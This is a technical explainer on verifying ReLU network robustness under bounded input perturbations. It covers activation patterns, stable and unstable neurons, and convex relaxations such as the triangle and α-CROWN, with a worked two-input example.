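# Activation patterns of ReLU networks under bounded input perturbations: always-active, always-inactive and unstable neurons

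## ReLU networks, perturbation balls and what a robustness verifier must decide

A ReLU network is a neural network built from weighted sums and a nonlinear function, the rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. These operations are simple enough that one can state exact questions about the network and sometimes prove the answers. Robustness verification, for example, is the attempt to prove that no adversarial example exists close to a given input. For an image classifier, an adversarial example is an image that someone has altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to change the classifier's answer.

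The difficulty of the proof depends a good deal on how individual neurons behave as the input varies. Some stay positive over the whole neighbourhood, and some never rise above zero. The difficulty comes from the neurons that cross zero.

### The network and its activation pattern

A feed-forward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer takes the vector h that comes out of the layer before, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector of biases b. The result is a vector of preactivations, one for each neuron:

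z = W h + b

In every layer except the last, the network then applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to each preactivation separately and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer has no ReLU, and its values are the logits, one score per class. The predicted class is the one with the largest logit. Many classifiers add a softmax, which turns the logits into probabilities, but a verifier can leave it out because, as Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2023) note in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, softmax does not change which score is largest.

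The definition also covers convolutional networks, because a convolutional layer is equivalent to a fully connected one with many zero and repeated weights. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) point out in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that shortcut connections and batch normalization, both common in image networks, are also linear after training, so the definition covers them too.

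A network with two inputs is small enough to follow by hand, and it will serve for every calculation from here on. Its first layer has four neurons:

z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2, z3 = x1 + 3, z4 = x2 − 2

Write a_i for ReLU(z_i). The second layer also has four neurons, which share their weights and differ only in the bias c:

w_c = a1 + a2 − a3 + c, for c = 0, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5

There are two classes. The correct one has the constant logit 0.75 and the other has the logit ReLU(w_2.5), so the lead of the correct class is

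m = 0.75 − ReLU(w_2.5)

Only one second-layer neuron affects m, and a4 affects nothing. The neurons that don't affect m are included for comparison because their preactivations behave differently from w_2.5 as the input changes.

At the input (0.8, 0.4) the calculation runs as follows.

| Neuron | Preactivation | After ReLU | Active? |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 | 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| z2 | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
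| z3 | 0.8 + 3 = 3.8 | 3.8 | 1 |
| z4 | 0.4 − 2 = −1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| w_0 | 1.2 + 0.4 − 3.8 = −2.2 | 0 | 0 |
| w_1.5 | −2.2 + 1.5 = −0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| w_2.5 | −2.2 + 2.5 = 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| w_3.5 | −2.2 + 3.5 = 1.3 | 1.3 | 1 |

So m = 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45, and the network classifies this input correctly. The last column, read downwards, is the input's activation pattern, which is (1, 1, 1, 0) for the first layer and (0, 0, 1, 1) for the second. *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (Chaudhari and Moura, 2025) defines the pattern the same way, as a vector with a 1 for each hidden neuron whose preactivation is positive and a 0 for each of the others.

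Once the pattern is known, the ReLUs drop out of the formula. An active ReLU is the identity and an inactive one is zero, so for every input with the pattern above,

w_2.5 = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) − (x1 + 3) + 2.5 = x1 − 0.5

and m = 1.25 − x1. That is an affine function, meaning a linear function plus a constant. At x1 = 0.8 it gives 0.45 again, as it should.

The same substitution works for a network of any size. Let D_k be the diagonal matrix that carries the pattern of layer k on its diagonal, so that multiplying by D_k keeps the active neurons and deletes the inactive ones. Chaudhari and Moura start from C_1 = W_1 and d_1 = b_1 and build up layer by layer:

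C_(k+1) = W_(k+1) D_k C_k

d_(k+1) = W_(k+1) D_k d_k + b_(k+1)

The preactivations of layer k are then C_k x + d_k, which gives the logits when k is the last layer. This formula holds for exactly the inputs that have this activation pattern. The condition that neuron i is active is now a linear inequality in x, so these inputs form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) calls it an activation region.

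Different activation patterns usually give different affine functions. At (−0.8, 0.4) both z1 and z2 are negative, and the formula becomes m = 1.25 + x1. But two patterns can share the same function, and Hanin and Rolnick warn against assuming otherwise. Four activation regions meet at (0, 0), because z1 and z2 can each take either sign nearby, yet w_2.5 is close to −0.5 in all four and m equals 0.75 throughout. At (0, 0) itself z1 and z2 are exactly zero. The definition counts them as inactive, but counting them as active would give the same output, because the network is continuous and the formulas on the two sides of a boundary agree on the boundary.

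### The perturbation ball

"Close to a given input" needs a definition too. The usual one is a ball: all inputs x′ whose distance from the given input x is at most some radius ε. Three ways of measuring the distance are in common use. With δ = x′ − x,

- the L_1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, |δ_1| + |δ_2| + …
- the L_2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of δ
- the L_∞ norm is the largest single change, max |δ_i|

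For two inputs, the L_1 ball is a diamond, the L_2 ball is a disc and the L_∞ ball is a square, as Li, Xie and Li (2020) illustrate in *SoK*, their survey of certified robustness. With the same ε, the diamond lies inside the disc and the disc inside the square, so a proof for the L_∞ ball also covers the other two. The L_∞ ball lets every pixel move independently by up to ε. It is the most common choice in the verification literature, according to Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*. It is also convenient because two linear inequalities per coordinate, −ε ≤ x′_i − x_i ≤ ε, describe it completely. The L_1 ball also has flat sides, but the L_2 ball is round, so no finite set of linear inequalities describes it exactly.

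Images need one more restriction because their pixel values must lie between 0 and 1 after normalization. Tjeng and colleagues therefore intersect the ball with the set of valid inputs. If ε = 0.1, a pixel with value 0.03 may range over [0, 0.13] instead of [−0.07, 0.13]. The clipped set is still a box, but smaller, and the reduction is considerable for images with large areas of pure black or white. Typical radii are 0.1 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 2/255 or 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

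In the small network, the given input is (0, 0), and the L_∞ ball of radius 1 around it is the square −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1. The inputs are plain numbers with no required range, so the square needs no clipping.

### The margin

A classifier is robust at x if it predicts the correct class y at every point of the ball. Li and colleagues turn this into a minimization. For each wrong class y′, let

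M(y, y′) = the minimum over the ball of f_y(x′) − f_y′(x′)

where f_y is the logit of class y. This is the smallest lead that the correct class ever has over y′. If M(y, y′) is positive for every wrong class, the network is robust at x. With ten classes that makes nine minimizations, or equivalently one statement: the smallest margin between the correct logit and any other over the ball is positive.

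*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) states the general verification problem as showing that every input that meets a given input condition yields an output that meets a given output condition. Robustness is the case where the input condition is that the input lies in the ball and the output condition is that the correct logit is the largest.

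A verifier needs only the sign of M, so it can stop as soon as the sign is certain, which is often long before it could compute the exact minimum. The small network has a single wrong class, so the verifier must decide whether m stays positive on the whole square. The value of m is 0.75 at the centre and 0.45 at (0.8, 0.4).

### Attacks, exact verifiers and bounded verifiers

One way to look for an answer is to run an attack, which searches the ball for a counterexample, a point with a negative margin. It typically follows the gradient of the margin downhill and steps back into the ball whenever it leaves. An attack that starts at (0.8, 0.4), where m = 1.25 − x1, moves towards larger x1 and stops at (1, 0.4), on the edge of the square, where m = 0.25. An attack that starts at the centre cannot move at all, because m is constant there and its gradient is zero.

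Neither run found a counterexample, but this doesn't prove that none exists. The first run does show that the minimum of m is at most 0.25. In general, an attack can settle the question only by finding a counterexample, which anyone can then check. Tjeng and colleagues recall several published defences that withstood the attacks available at the time but were defeated by new ones soon afterwards.

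A bounded verifier computes a proven lower bound on the true minimum, usually by replacing the network with a simpler model whose possible outputs include all of the network's. For the small network, a lower bound of 0.1 would prove robustness. A lower bound of −1 would not, because the true minimum could lie anywhere between −1 and 0.25, the value the attack found. The literature calls such methods incomplete because they may fail to certify a robust input, though they never certify one that is not robust.

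Given enough time, an exact (or complete) verifier returns either a proof of robustness or a genuine counterexample for every input. On one MNIST classifier with ε = 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and proved robustness for all the others, so exactly 95.62% of the images were robust. Attacks alone give only an upper limit on that share, because an image looks robust when an attack misses its adversarial examples. Bounded verifiers give a lower limit. Li and colleagues observe that an attack that always found an adversarial example when one existed would itself be an exact verifier.

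Exact verification is NP-complete, and practical runs have a time limit. If an exact verifier reaches the limit without an answer, the case stays undecided, as it does when a bounded verifier is inconclusive. Xiao and colleagues gave an exact verifier up to an hour per image on a small MNIST network trained against attacks, and it proved robustness for 19 of the first 100 test images. The network may well have been robust on many more. Tjeng and colleagues stress that a longer limit lets an exact verifier settle more cases, whereas a bounded verifier that has finished with a negative bound gains nothing from more time.

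Most leading tools now combine the two approaches. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes a design in which the tool first computes a lower bound on the margin that takes little compute. If that bound is negative, the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and bounds each one. The tool α,β-CROWN, which works similarly, won the field's annual competition in 2025. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that tools earned 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, earned none for "unknown" or a timeout, and lost 150 for a wrong answer.

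### Linear programs and mixed-integer programs

Verifiers repeatedly solve two kinds of optimization problem. A linear program minimizes a linear function of real variables, subject to linear equations and inequalities. Solvers find the exact minimum in polynomial time, even for very large problems.

A mixed-integer linear program is a linear program in which some variables must be integers, often just 0 or 1. A 0–1 variable can express a choice between two cases, which an ordinary linear program cannot. No known polynomial-time algorithm solves all mixed-integer linear programs.

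If all inputs in an L_∞ ball had the same activation pattern, robustness verification would need only one linear program for each wrong class, because the margin would be affine and the ball is defined by linear inequalities. For the pattern found at (0.8, 0.4) in the small network, the linear program minimizes 1.25 − x1 over the part of the square where that pattern holds. The minimum is 0.25, at x1 = 1, so the attack had already found the worst point in that region.

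But the square contains other patterns, such as the one at (−0.8, 0.4), and m could still be negative in one of those regions. With eight neurons, it would be feasible to solve a linear program for every pattern. Tjeng and colleagues verified networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. At that size nobody could work through every combination, and the number of neurons that can change sign within the ball matters a great deal.

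## The three classes: always active, always inactive and unstable

Let the input move through the whole perturbation ball and follow the preactivation z of one neuron. Since z changes continuously and the ball is a closed set in one piece, z has a smallest and a largest value on the ball and takes every value in between. This interval is the neuron's true range. The neuron is

- always active if z ≥ 0 at every point of the ball
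- always inactive if z ≤ 0 at every point of the ball
- unstable if z is positive at some point of the ball and negative at another

Always-active and always-inactive neurons are both stable because a single linear piece of the ReLU, called a phase, describes each of them on the whole ball. An unstable neuron needs both phases.

A verifier rarely knows the true range, so it computes bounds l and u that satisfy l ≤ z ≤ u on the ball. Tjeng and colleagues call a neuron "stably inactive" if u ≤ 0, "stably active" if l ≥ 0 and "unstable" otherwise. The first condition proves that the neuron is always inactive, and the second proves that it is always active. A neuron labelled unstable may still be stable, because the bounds may be looser than the true range. They can be much looser in deeper layers, but the first layer has an exact formula.

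### What a stable neuron allows

If a neuron is always active, ReLU(z) = z throughout the ball, so one can replace its ReLU with the identity and fold the resulting weighted sum into the weights of the next layer. If a neuron is always inactive, its output is zero throughout the ball, so one can delete it along with its outgoing weights. Neither step changes the network's output inside the ball, though either may change it outside.

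*Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (Serra, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) uses these replacements to shrink networks. It requires neurons to be stable over all valid inputs, which for MNIST are all images with 784 pixel values between 0 and 1. The method removed about 20% of the neurons and 40% of the connections from MNIST classifiers trained with a penalty on large weights, and the smaller networks computed exactly the same function on every valid image.

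An unstable neuron permits neither replacement. The identity is wrong where z is negative, and zero is wrong where z is positive.

### When every neuron is stable

If every neuron in the network is stable on the ball, each ReLU acts as either the identity or zero throughout the ball, so the logits are affine functions of the input there, as they are for a fixed activation pattern. The logit of the correct class y minus that of a wrong class y′ is therefore g·x′ + c, with the same vector g and constant c for every input x′ in the ball.

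To find its smallest value, write x′ = x + δ. The lead changes by g·δ, and the only question is how negative g·δ can become when δ has length at most ε. The answer depends on the norm:

- In the L_∞ ball every coordinate may change by ε. The worst δ moves each one by the full ε against the sign of its weight, for a total of −ε(|g_1| + |g_2| + …).
- In the L_2 ball the worst δ points straight against g, and the change is −ε times the Euclidean length of g.
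- In the L_1 ball the coordinates share a total of ε. The worst δ spends all of it on the coordinate with the largest weight, and the change is −ε max |g_i|.

In each case the change is −ε‖g‖_q, where q satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1 and 1/∞ counts as zero. The L_q norm is called the dual of the L_p norm. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, obtain the general case from Hölder's inequality, |g·δ| ≤ ‖g‖_q ‖δ‖_p, in which some δ always attains equality. The minimum lead is then

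M(y, y′) = f_y(x) − f_y′(x) − ε‖g‖_q

Verification then needs one norm for each wrong class and no search.

No neuron in the small network is unstable on the L_∞ ball of radius 0.1 around (0.8, 0.4). In the first layer, z1 stays between 1.0 and 1.4, z2 between 0.2 and 0.6, z3 near 3.8 and z4 near −1.6. In the second layer, w_2.5 = x1 − 0.5 stays between 0.2 and 0.4, and the other three pre-activations also keep their signs. Hence m = 1.25 − x1 on the whole ball, its gradient is g = (−1, 0), and its minimum is 0.45 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.35.

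### The exact range in the first layer

A first-layer preactivation z = w·x + b is affine whatever the rest of the network does, so the same calculation gives its true range on a ball around x0:

z(x0) − ε‖w‖_q to z(x0) + ε‖w‖_q

The neuron is stable exactly when |z(x0)| ≥ ε‖w‖_q. It is then always active if z(x0) is positive and always inactive if z(x0) is negative. Geometrically, the points with z = 0 form a hyperplane at distance |z(x0)| / ‖w‖_q from x0, and the neuron is unstable when the ball contains points on both sides of this hyperplane.

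Take a neuron with w = (3, 4) and z(x0) = 1.2, and let ε = 0.2.

| Ball | ‖w‖_q | Range of z | Class | Unstable above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | −0.2 to 2.6 | unstable | ε ≈ 0.171 |
| L_2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 0.2 to 2.2 | always active | ε = 0.24 |
| L_1 | max(3, 4) = 4 | 0.4 to 2.0 | always active | ε = 0.3 |

At equal ε, the L_∞ ball is the largest of the L_1, L_2 and L_∞ balls, and in high dimensions it is much larger than the other two. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, an L_∞ ball of radius 0.1 reaches an L_2 distance of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 and an L_1 distance of 78.4, before clipping to valid pixel values. A comparison at equal ε therefore doesn't show that L_∞ perturbations are inherently more likely to make a neuron unstable.

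Researchers therefore use a different radius for each norm. On MNIST, *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (Croce and Hein, 2019) uses 1 for L_1, 0.3 for L_2 and 0.1 for L_∞, so that none of the balls contains another. At these radii, the norm that can move z the most depends on the neuron's weights. If a single pixel has weight 1 and the rest have weight 0, z can move by 1, 0.3 or 0.1 respectively. If all 784 weights are 1, it can move by 1, 8.4 or 78.4. A proof of stability in one norm is therefore weak evidence of stability in another, and the same is true of robustness. On ordinarily trained networks, Croce and Hein found that none of the adversarial examples from their L_1 attack lay in the L_∞ ball, and none from their L_∞ attack lay in the L_1 ball.

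The formula needs a small correction when pixel values are clipped to their valid range. Consider a neuron with z = 5v + 0.1, where v is a pixel with value 0.03, and let ε = 0.1. The formula gives a range of −0.25 to 0.75, but v cannot fall below 0, so the true range is 0.1 to 0.75 and the neuron is always active. Pixels still vary independently in a clipped L_∞ ball, so setting each pixel to the end of its interval that minimizes z gives the exact lower bound, and setting each to the opposite end gives the exact upper bound. Tjeng and colleagues use only this interval calculation in the first layer, because slower methods could not give tighter bounds.

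### How the class depends on the input and the radius

The first layer of the small network, on the L_∞ ball of radius 1 around (0, 0), contains all three classes.

| Neuron | Value at (0, 0) | ‖w‖_1 | Range of z | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z1 = x1 + x2 | 0 | 2 | −2 to 2 | unstable |
| z2 = x1 − x2 | 0 | 2 | −2 to 2 | unstable |
| z3 = x1 + 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 to 4 | always active |
| z4 = x2 − 2 | −2 | 1 | −3 to −1 | always inactive |

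On this square a3 = x1 + 3, which gives

w_2.5 = a1 + a2 − x1 − 0.5

The network is small enough to go further by hand. Since ReLU(t) = (t + |t|)/2, the sum a1 + a2 equals x1 + (|x1 + x2| + |x1 − x2|)/2, and the last term is just the larger of |x1| and |x2|. Therefore

w_2.5 = max(|x1|, |x2|) − 0.5

On an L_∞ ball of radius ε ≤ 1 around the origin, max(|x1|, |x2|) ranges from 0 to ε, so the true range of w_2.5 is −0.5 to ε − 0.5. The neuron is always inactive up to ε = 0.5 and unstable above that. At radius 1, its range is −0.5 to 0.5. The other second-layer neurons each differ from it by a constant, so w_0 and w_1.5 are always inactive and w_3.5 is always active. Three of the eight neurons are unstable at this radius: z1, z2 and w_2.5.

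The formula also shows that m is at least 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 everywhere on the square, so the small network is robust there. A verifier does not have this formula and must calculate the answer.

In a fixed network, enlarging a ball around a fixed input adds points and removes none, so a neuron's range can widen but never shrink. A stable neuron may therefore become unstable, but not the reverse. De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) observed the same trend in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, although this argument does not apply there because they trained a new network for each radius. The larger the radius, the more neurons had bounds on both sides of zero during training.

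Moving the centre of the ball can make a stable neuron unstable or an unstable one stable. At the origin, z1 and z2 are both zero, so they are unstable on every ball around it, however small. Around (0.8, 0.4), z1 is always active up to an L_∞ radius of 0.6, and z2 up to 0.2. The number of unstable neurons therefore depends on the input, the norm and the radius as well as the network, and it can be quite different for another image.

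The set can also be just part of a ball. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents a verifier that looks for neurons that are stable on only part of the input region. When the verifier splits the region into smaller parts, each neuron's true range shrinks or stays the same, and some unstable neurons become stable there.

### Stable neurons and an unchanged label

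Stability is a statement about hidden neurons and robustness is a statement about the predicted class. Neither implies the other.

The predicted label can change within a region where every neuron is stable. Suppose the correct class in the small network had the constant logit 0.35 instead of 0.75. Its lead at (0.8, 0.4) would be 0.05. All eight neurons are stable on the L_∞ ball of radius 0.1 around that point, so the network is affine there, but the lead would still fall as low as −0.05. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) similarly note in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* that a gradient that stays constant near an input may still be large, and that a large gradient makes adversarial examples more likely.

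Conversely, the label can stay the same while neurons are unstable, as it does on the square of radius 1.

Croce and colleagues relate the two properties through two distances. The first is the distance from x to the edge of its activation region, the set of inputs with the same activation pattern. Every preactivation is affine inside the region, so this distance is the smallest value of |z(x)| / ‖∇z(x)‖_q over all hidden neurons, where ∇z is the gradient with respect to the input. The second is the distance from x to the nearest point where the region's affine formula would change the class. If the edge of the region is nearer, the class cannot change within that distance, so it is a guaranteed robust radius. If the class boundary is nearer, its distance is exactly the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation.

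At (0.8, 0.4) in the original network, z2 is the first neuron to reach zero, at an L_∞ distance of 0.4/2 = 0.2. This guarantees robustness up to 0.2, but the predicted class does not change until x1 = 1.25, so the true radius is 0.45. In the L_1 norm, w_2.5 reaches zero first, at a distance of 0.3, and z2 reaches zero at 0.4.

The guarantee is usually much weaker on real networks. Croce and colleagues report that the activation regions of normally trained networks are too small for the guarantee to cover a useful radius. A ball of practical size nearly always makes some neurons unstable.

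### Dead neurons and ReLU pruning

Always-inactive neurons are easy to confuse with dead ones. Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, defines a dead unit as one whose weighted input is negative on every example the network ever sees. Such a unit always outputs zero and receives no training signal, so ordinary training cannot revive it. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) calls a neuron inactive if it outputs zero on the entire training set, and dead if it becomes inactive during training and stays so.

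These definitions concern a finite set of examples, whereas an always-inactive neuron is zero at all of the infinitely many points in one ball. A dead neuron with z = −0.01 at some image may well become active when the pixels change slightly, and a neuron that is always inactive around one image may be strongly active on another. The second case is common. In one layer of several image classifiers, *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) found that 51% to 79% of the units were dead for some classes and alive for others late in training.

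Terminology varies between papers. *Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks* (2024) calls a neuron "dead" if it outputs zero on a single input, where most papers call it "inactive". *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) calls a neuron "always active" if it is positive on every input in a finite sample.

Xiao and colleagues used such a count over examples in a heuristic called ReLU pruning. If a ReLU is active on every training image, they replace it with the identity, and if it is inactive on every training image, they replace it with zero. Neither replacement changes the network's output on those images. They also replace ReLUs that are active on fewer than 10% of the training images with zero, and those that are inactive on fewer than 10% with the identity. This changes the function, but on an MNIST network test accuracy fell only from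 98.99% to 98.94%, while the average time to solve a verification problem fell from 11.71 to 6.43 seconds.

The proofs that follow are sound for the pruned network, but they may not hold for the original. A ReLU that is active on every training image may still switch off at a perturbed image, and there the two networks can disagree. Replacing a neuron that is stable on the ball does not change the network's output for any input in the ball.

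Training images can still help to find stable neurons by ruling out unstable ones. If one image activates a neuron and another does not, the neuron is unstable over the set of valid inputs. Serra and colleagues therefore run the training set through the network first. They then use mixed-integer programming only for the neurons that were active for every training image or inactive for every one, because examples alone cannot prove that a neuron is stable.

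### When a bound is exactly zero

On the L_∞ ball of radius 0.2 around (0.8, 0.4), z2 ranges from 0 to 0.8 and equals zero only at the corner (0.6, 0.6). The neuron is always active, because ReLU(0) = 0 and so replacing the ReLU with the identity gives the right output even at that corner. The activation pattern at the corner still has a 0 for z2, since the pattern has a 1 only where the preactivation is positive. A neuron with z = 0 on the whole ball is both always active and always inactive, and replacing its ReLU with either the identity or zero gives the right output.

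Papers treat these borderline cases differently:

- Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, use l ≥ 0, u ≤ 0 and l < 0 < u, and describe the three sets as a partition, although a neuron with l = u = 0 belongs to two of them.
- De Bartolomeis and colleagues count a neuron as unstable when l ≤ 0 ≤ u, so a neuron with l = 0 is both active and unstable.
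- Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, first require l > 0 for an active neuron, but a theorem later in the same paper needs only l ≥ 0.
- Xiao and colleagues define a stable ReLU as one whose preactivation has the same sign everywhere in the ball. Read literally, this makes z2 unstable in the example above, yet their rule for computed bounds replaces it with the identity because l ≥ 0.

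Whether a neuron with a bound of exactly zero counts as unstable hardly matters for freshly computed bounds, since few are exactly zero. It matters once a verifier starts to split neurons. In an example from Duong and colleagues, the verifier splits a neuron with bounds −0.6 and 1.2 into an active case with bounds 0 and 1.2 and an inactive case with bounds −0.6 and 0. The ReLU is linear in each case, but under the rule l ≤ 0 ≤ u the neuron would still count as unstable in both, and a verifier that followed the rule could split it again without gaining anything.

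## How an unstable neuron is approximated and how much error that adds

Suppose a verifier has bounds l and u on a neuron's preactivation z and must describe the output y = ReLU(z) with linear constraints. If the bounds prove the neuron stable, y = z (always active) or y = 0 (always inactive) describes the output exactly.

If l < 0 < u, the graph of y against z bends at zero. A linear program cannot represent this graph exactly, because linear constraints always define a convex set, which contains the whole segment between any two of its points. The points (l, 0) and (u, u) are on the graph, but the segment between them runs above it. The verifier therefore replaces the graph with a relaxation, a convex set that contains it. Lower bounds on the margin remain valid, but the relaxation also includes pairs (z, y) that no input produces, and the minimum may occur at one of them.

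The verifier has to approximate a neuron whenever its bounds for that neuron lie on both sides of zero. A stable neuron with bounds this loose therefore adds error in the same way as an unstable one.

### The triangle relaxation

The smallest convex set that contains the graph is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Three inequalities describe it:

y ≥ 0

y ≥ z

y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

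The last one is the line through (l, 0) and (u, u). Salman, Yang and colleagues credit this relaxation to Ehlers (2017) in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019).

The two lower sides coincide with the ReLU, so all the error lies under the upper side. To the left of zero the ReLU is zero and the gap is the height of the line, u(z − l)/(u − l), which grows with z. To the right of zero the gap is u(z − l)/(u − l) − z = −l(u − z)/(u − l), which shrinks as z grows. The gap is therefore largest at z = 0, where it equals

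−lu/(u − l)

The side of the triangle from (l, 0) to (0, 0) has length −l, and the height above that side is u, so the triangle's area is −lu/2.

| l | u | Largest gap | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| −1 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| −0.01 | 3 | about 0.01 | 0.015 |

Although each row describes one unstable neuron, the gap in the last row is about 75 times smaller than in the row above. In general, the gap is smaller than both |l| and u, but at least half of the smaller one. A neuron whose range barely crosses zero therefore adds little error, however far the range extends on the other side.

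The error also depends on the neuron's outgoing weights. A neuron with a gap of 0.75 and an outgoing weight of 0.01 can shift a preactivation in the next layer by at most 0.0075. The triangle allows outputs that are too large but none that are too small, so the direction of the error matters as well. In the small network, m = 0.75 − ReLU(w_2.5) falls as the ReLU's output rises, so only the upper side of the triangle can make the lower bound on m too low.

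### A single lower line

A linear program with a triangle at every unstable neuron needs a solver, and a large network needs many such programs. Faster verifiers keep the upper line and replace the two lower sides with one line,

y ≥ αz, with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1

The lower bound αz is valid because it is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. With one line bounding the ReLU from above and one from below, the verifier can substitute backward from the output to the input without a solver.

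The set between the two lines is larger than the triangle. Its height is −αl at the left end and (1 − α)u at the right end, so its area is

(u − l)(−αl + (1 − α)u)/2

| Lower boundary | Area for l = −1, u = 3 | Area for l = −0.01, u = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| y ≥ 0 (α = 0) | 6 | 4.5 |
| parallel to the upper line, α = u/(u − l) | 3 | 0.03 |
| y ≥ z (α = 1) | 2 | 0.015 |
| both y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z (triangle) | 1.5 | 0.015 |

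A poor choice of α can cause a large error in a neuron that would otherwise add almost none. With α = 0, the relaxation allows the neuron in the last column to output 0 at z = 3, where its true output is 3.

Fast-Lin, the method of Weng and colleagues, uses the parallel line. The area is linear in α, so it is always smallest at α = 0 or α = 1. The verifiers CROWN and DeepPoly use α = 1 if u is larger than |l| and α = 0 otherwise, which gives the smaller of the two areas.

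The smallest area need not give the best bound, however. In the small network on the square of radius 1, w_2.5 = a1 + a2 − x1 − 0.5. If z1 and z2 share the same α, their lower lines give

w_2.5 ≥ α(x1 + x2) + α(x1 − x2) − x1 − 0.5 = (2α − 1)x1 − 0.5

With α = 0 or α = 1, the lower bound is −1.5. With α = 1/2, the x1 terms cancel and the bound is −0.5, which is exact. Both neurons have bounds −2 and 2, so the area is 4 for every α and can't be used to choose α.

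*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes α-CROWN as a method that treats the slopes as trainable parameters and adjusts them by gradient descent to improve the certified output bound. Each step requires a full backward pass through the network. Every slope α between 0 and 1 is valid, so the verifier can stop after any step and still have a sound bound.

### What happens when two neurons share their inputs

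Tuning the slopes does nothing for the upper bound on w_2.5. The upper lines for z1 and z2 are a1 ≤ z1/2 + 1 and a2 ≤ z2/2 + 1, and their sum is

a1 + a2 ≤ x1 + 2

The true value is x1 + max(|x1|, |x2|), which never exceeds x1 + 1 on the square. At the centre, both neurons have z = 0, where each one's gap is largest, so the error is 1 + 1 = 2. At the corner (1, 1), the error is still 1.

The bound gives w_2.5 ≤ 1.5, but the true maximum is 0.5, so the verifier can conclude only that m ≥ 0.75 − 1.5 = −0.75. The network is robust because the true minimum of m is 0.25, but a verifier that relaxes z1 and z2 separately cannot prove it.

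The error arises because the verifier relaxes the neurons over a set that includes pairs (z1, z2) no input in the square can produce. The separate bounds −2 ≤ z1 ≤ 2 and −2 ≤ z2 ≤ 2 form a box that contains (2, 2), where a1 + a2 = 4, but that pair would need x1 = 2, which is outside the square. The pairs that can occur form the diamond |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2, which has half the area of the box.

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) distinguishes "functional loss" from "geometric loss", the error from replacing the set of reachable preactivations with a box. α-CROWN has no functional loss for a weighted sum of one layer's outputs, because the best slopes give the exact minimum over the box of preactivation bounds. The remaining error is geometric loss, which can be large. If the preactivations of n neurons fill a ball, the corners of the surrounding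 box are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or ten times as far for 100 neurons.

*SDP-CROWN* (2025) reduces this loss for L_2 balls. It keeps the slopes of a linear bound that holds on the surrounding box and recomputes the constant term so that the bound needs to hold only on the ball. This adds one parameter per layer.

### The convex relaxation barrier

The triangle is the smallest convex relaxation of y = ReLU(z) between l and u. Methods that relax each neuron separately, as a function of its own preactivation, therefore cannot give tighter bounds than a linear program that uses the triangle at every unstable neuron and computes every l and u in the same way. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. They also prove that it applies to verifiers that solve the dual problem, an alternative formulation that yields lower bounds directly.

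To measure how much the barrier matters in practice, Salman and colleagues solved the full linear programs on a 1,000-node cluster, using more than 22 CPU-years. One of their MNIST networks had two hidden layers of 100 neurons each and was trained adversarially, on images altered by an attack. At ε = 0.1, a fast method with one lower line failed to certify 71.34% of the test images, and the full linear program failed on 61.59%. An exact verifier, given an hour per image, showed that at most 34.37% were not robust. The network was therefore robust on at least 27% of the images where the best possible triangle relaxation could not prove it.

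The gap was much smaller for a network of the same size trained to minimize a bound from such a relaxation. For that network, the full linear program failed to verify 17.24% of the images, while 14.45% were actually not robust. The looseness of the triangle relaxation thus depends heavily on the network.

On small MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues compared the lower bounds from bounded verifiers with the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example with a chosen wrong label, averaged over 100 images. In the L_∞ norm, the best lower bound from any bounded verifier was less than half the true distance, so a network that was robust up to 0.1 would be verifiable only up to about 0.05. The gap was wider in deeper networks, and they note that bounded verifiers do badly on networks trained without taking the verifier into account.

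These measurements date from 2017 and 2018, before α-CROWN. Salman and colleagues reported similar results in 2019. On ten MNIST images, for networks with normal or adversarial training, the certified radius was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest perturbation found by an attack. Part of that gap may be due to the attack, which can miss closer adversarial examples.

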